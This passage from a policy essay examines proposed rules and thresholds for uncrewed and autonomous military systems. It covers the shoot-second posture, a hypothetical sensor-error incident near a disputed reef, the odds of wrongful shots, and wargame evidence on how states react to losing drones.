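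Ideally, the rules would be written so that a state harms itself by breaking them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. For autonomous systems, Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second posture", under which a system fires only after someone has fired at it. If every state adopted this posture and all their systems worked properly, no system would start a fight. A government could also declare the rule on its own, so that other states know what to expect from its systems.

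The agreement could include advance notice of deployments in disputed waters, a hotline, and areas closed to autonomous systems. Closing an area is difficult because a government may fear that keeping its drones out will weaken its claim to the territory. The proposal also includes markings, such as lights or radio signals, to show how autonomous a system is. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as ambiguity. For instance, a captain who sees a light that means "remotely piloted" might expect a person to be in control, even though the aircraft has just lost its radio link and switched to automatic operation.

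The idea was still new when the charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether it was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at a workshop that the grant helped fund guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all previous days combined.

The most developed proposal is CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart. He proposes that the United States and its allies first declare rules for their own uncrewed craft. The United States and China would then amend their existing maritime understandings, and later negotiate a fuller agreement. That agreement would provide radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, forbid either side from blinding their navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off them. Shugart also wants a way for a state to signal that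 it has lost control of a craft. Breaking Defense reported that experts who tried out the ideas in a tabletop game concluded that the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused or cheated.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes a looser version, a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on the US-China maritime talks. Governments would probably accept a forum more readily than rules of conduct, but it would not give a captain rules for responding to an approaching drone.

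### What a threshold can refer to

A threshold can be based on what a system does, what it attacks, how much harm results, or who made the decision. Shugart's list of what a rival can and cannot check helps in comparing these options. A rival can often see where an uncrewed craft is, how it moves, what markings it carries and sometimes whether it is armed. The rival probably cannot tell whether the craft is under remote control or operating by itself, or what instructions it has for firing when threatened. Sometimes the rival cannot even tell which country owns the craft.

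A rule about a physical act, such as firing a missile or passing within a set distance of a ship, is easy to monitor. It becomes much harder to monitor if it includes a condition about human approval, as Kahl's proposed pledge on peacetime encounters does.

If a rule protects a type of target, such as NC3, a rival's ability to observe a breach depends mainly on the method of attack. A missile strike that destroys an early-warning radar is obvious, but a cyber intrusion may go unnoticed, and even a victim who finds it may be unable to show that AI was involved. This is a weakness in Kahl's NC3 pledge, which forbids only interference that uses AI. A government that loses its early warning will be just as frightened if the attack did not use AI. A pledge against any interference with NC3 would be easier to judge, though governments may be less willing to make it because it would restrict more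 of their existing weapons.

Thresholds are also hard to write for satellites. When a satellite stops working, its operator may not know whether an attack or a fault is responsible. Sun points out that nuclear and conventional forces share satellite links, as well as some missiles and bombers, so separating the two forces may be impractical. A rule that protected only "nuclear" satellites would therefore leave the two sides arguing about which ones qualified.

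Data centres are even harder to define as a protected target. A rival could see an explosion at one but could not tell from outside which of its computers served an army and which served a bank. If the rule protected every data centre, a military could protect its software by running it in one that also served civilians. If the rule protected only those with no military use, an attacker could claim that almost any large one fell outside it.

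Effects such as deaths or lost territory are usually the easiest to observe, although a government may hide its own casualties or dispute who caused them. A threshold based on effects also avoids the need to define autonomy. But it cannot prevent the first harmful act, and luck may decide whether a state crosses it, since the same missile may hit an empty deck or a crowded cabin.

The last type of threshold limits which decisions a government may delegate to software. The Shenzhen understanding on "major military actions" is one example. Such rules address people's worries about military AI most directly, but a rival has almost no way to observe a breach. Sun says governments should be able to show that human control is real, because the person's role in many systems is only a formality. A state could record who approved each shot and show the records after an incident, but a suspicious rival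 might think they were forged.

### A sensor error near a disputed reef

Suppose a country called Northland flies an armed uncrewed aircraft near a disputed reef in peacetime. Southland, its rival, sends a patrol vessel to the same waters. A fault in the aircraft's infrared sensor makes a flash of sunlight on the vessel's deck look like a missile launch. The aircraft's software has permission to fire in self-defence, so it launches a missile without human approval, killing two sailors.

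A shoot-second posture would not have prevented this, because the aircraft's data indicated that Southland had fired first. The posture stops a working system from starting a fight, but it depends on the same sensors that failed here.

The two governments might have agreed on any of three wordings beforehand:

| Wording | Did Northland cross the line? | What Southland can observe |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon may be used in peacetime unless a person authorises that use. | Yes | The missile, but not who or what decided to fire it |
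| No uncrewed craft may fire on a crewed vessel or aircraft in peacetime, for any reason. | Yes | Everything it needs to establish a breach |
| An attack that kills ten or more people counts as the start of an armed conflict. | No | The number of dead |

Under the wording about authorisation, Southland has to rely on Northland's account. Northland would probably blame the software whether or not that was true, because otherwise it would have to admit that an officer deliberately attacked the vessel. And if an officer did approve the shot after seeing the false missile warning on a screen, Northland would have kept its promise even though the same two sailors would be dead.

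The ban on firing for any reason lets Southland recognize a breach at once without knowing anything about the software. The drawback is that Northland's aircraft can't defend itself, so Southland's crews could shoot at it or try to force it down without fear of return fire. Northland might accept this for an uncrewed aircraft, but not for an expensive one that it could not easily replace.

The casualty wording gives Southland a reason to hold back from war because only two people died. But if the missile had hit a crowded cabin and killed twelve, the same sensor error would have crossed the threshold. A reckless commander might also take the figure of ten to mean that attacks with fewer deaths are acceptable.

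The wordings would work better together, each with its own response. Any shot at a crewed vessel could oblige Northland to ground that type of aircraft and contact Southland within an hour. If Northland stayed silent, or another of its aircraft fired, Southland would have better grounds for treating the attack as hostile. A high death toll could justify a stronger response even if Northland explained the attack. Sun suggests that crisis channels include technical means of distinguishing a failure from a hostile act, which would help here because Northland could send the sensor data with its apology.

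An hour may be too long if the incident happens during a serious US-China confrontation. Shugart notes that in naval missile warfare, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win. A commander who has just seen two sailors killed might fear losing the fleet while waiting for an explanation.

### The chance of at least one wrongful shot

Even very reliable systems could produce an accident like this if they met often enough. Suppose the chance of a wrongful shot in any one encounter is 1 in 10,000, and the systems meet 5,000 times in a year, or about 14 times a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrongful shots is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 percent, which leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one.

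If a person checks each decision to fire and stops 90 percent of the errors, the chance of a wrongful shot falls to 1 in 100,000 per encounter, and the chance of at least one over the year falls to about 5 percent. If the person stops only half of the errors, the chance over the year is about 22 percent.

In this illustrative example, the chance returns to 39 percent if there are ten times as many encounters, even if people still catch nine errors out of ten. A military that adds a human check and then buys many more drones may therefore be no less likely to cause an incident than before.

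The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but aircraft that run the same software may all fail in the same unusual light. For a given average error rate, this clustering raises the chance of a year without any wrongful shots, but also the chance of several on one day. A rival might find it much harder to accept that several missiles from different aircraft were an accident.

The 90 percent figure is the least certain part. An officer who sees the same false warning as the software may have no reason to refuse the shot, and automation bias could make refusal even rarer. Resnick Samotin (2026), who tested for automation bias in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. A force could measure its own figure by inserting false alarms into exercises and counting how many its officers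 catch.

If wrongful shots are this likely, an agreement that treated every shot as an act of war would be dangerous. A safer agreement would assume that accidents will happen and specify what each side must do after one.

### Whether losing a drone escalates less

The example so far has involved an uncrewed aircraft that kills people, but in the best-known real incidents the uncrewed aircraft was attacked. On 20 June 2019, during a period of high tension with the United States, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise attributes the restraint to the absence of a crew.

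*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two incidents in 2015 that allow a rough comparison of responses to losing crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The drone's lack of a crew may explain the difference, but the jet was also Russia's second loss in two months, and Russia may have been less willing to overlook a second one.

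To isolate the effect of having a crew on board, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team planned the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to plan.

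None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance of randomly assigning exactly those three to the crewed games is 1 in 35. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said the gloves were off, while players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

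Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious than an attack on a drone, even if nobody dies. A rule against attacking crewed craft would reflect this distinction, which a threshold based only on deaths would miss.

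These results have limits. The players were Americans with military experience, not elected leaders under pressure from voters, and the countries were fictional. The drones in the scenario were remotely piloted, so the games do not show how people would react to the loss of an autonomous one. The study is also weak evidence about the reef example, where a drone killed two sailors. If the presence of people drives retaliation, Southland might respond as strongly as it would to an attack by a crewed aircraft.

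Restraint after a drone loss may also encourage attacks on drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. A state might therefore lose many more aircraft without going to war, but feel it had to respond once the losses had weakened its forces enough.

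The Black Sea collision of 14 March 2023 fits this pattern. A Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, flew in front of it and then struck it, causing it to crash in international waters. The United States did not retaliate with force. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The agreement could be amended to cover uncrewed aircraft, but Shugart doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break them still can.

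Shugart sees one benefit in treating drones differently from crewed aircraft, which is that a leader can show resolve by shooting down a drone without killing anyone. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Rules that protected drones as strictly as crewed aircraft would remove this option and might leave a leader to choose between doing nothing and killing people. But if the rules did not protect drones at all, harassing them would become routine.

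### Clear lines and ambiguity

If a line is clear, a rival knows what to avoid and will find it harder to pass off a deliberate act as a misunderstanding. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules to cite. With a written rule against firing on crewed vessels, Southland could show other governments exactly what Northland had promised.

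The disadvantage is that a rival also learns how far it can go. China and India have agreements that limit weapons along their disputed border. When their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs, and men still died. Shugart thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths, but they did not stop the fighting, and some Indians now regard them as almost meaningless. A rule that only forbade firing at drones would have a similar weakness, because a pilot can destroy a drone without firing, as the Russian pilot did over the Black Sea.

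Rule-writers can reduce this problem by forbidding dangerous behaviour that comes before an attack, such as close passes and dumping fuel. A rival may still find an act that the rules don't mention, but it is likely to be less harmful. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took this approach by banning simulated attacks and other dangerous manoeuvres.

A cautious rival may stay further from a threshold if it does not know exactly where the threshold is. Ambiguity also lets a government overlook an incident without seeming to break its word. If Trump had announced before June 2019 that Iran would face air strikes for shooting down any American aircraft, he would have found it harder to settle for a cyberattack. But the other side may guess wrongly where the threshold is, as Washington did in Korea in 1950, and a bolder rival may take silence as permission.

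Decision time also affects the choice between stated and unstated thresholds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why the superpowers' proxy conflicts in the Cold War never became direct wars between them: both sides recognised certain nuclear red lines, could communicate, had hours to decide, and had some distance from the local forces they supported. If AI leaves leaders less time to decide, they will also have less time to work out where an unstated line lies.

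Another argument for clear thresholds is that someone has to write an autonomous system's instructions before it leaves base. Horowitz and Scharre observed in 2021 that a human officer could follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while the machines of that time could not. Newer language models can interpret such an order, but Payne's crisis games give commanders little reason to trust the interpretation. An engineer can program a minimum distance or a ban on firing at crewed ships, but not a limit that the government has deliberately left vague.

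Governments could state clearly which acts are forbidden and what explanation they expect after an accident, but leave open how they would retaliate. Commanders and engineers would then have rules to follow, but a rival could not predict the consequences of breaking them, and leaders could still accept an apology instead of retaliating.

Shugart's proposed agreement would let either side suspend its rules for uncrewed craft at any time, except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This makes the agreement weakest in a crisis, when it might matter most. But a state would have to declare the suspension, so its rival would learn that restraint was ending before any drone behaved differently. The declaration would itself be a threshold that both sides could see, though a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason not to make it.
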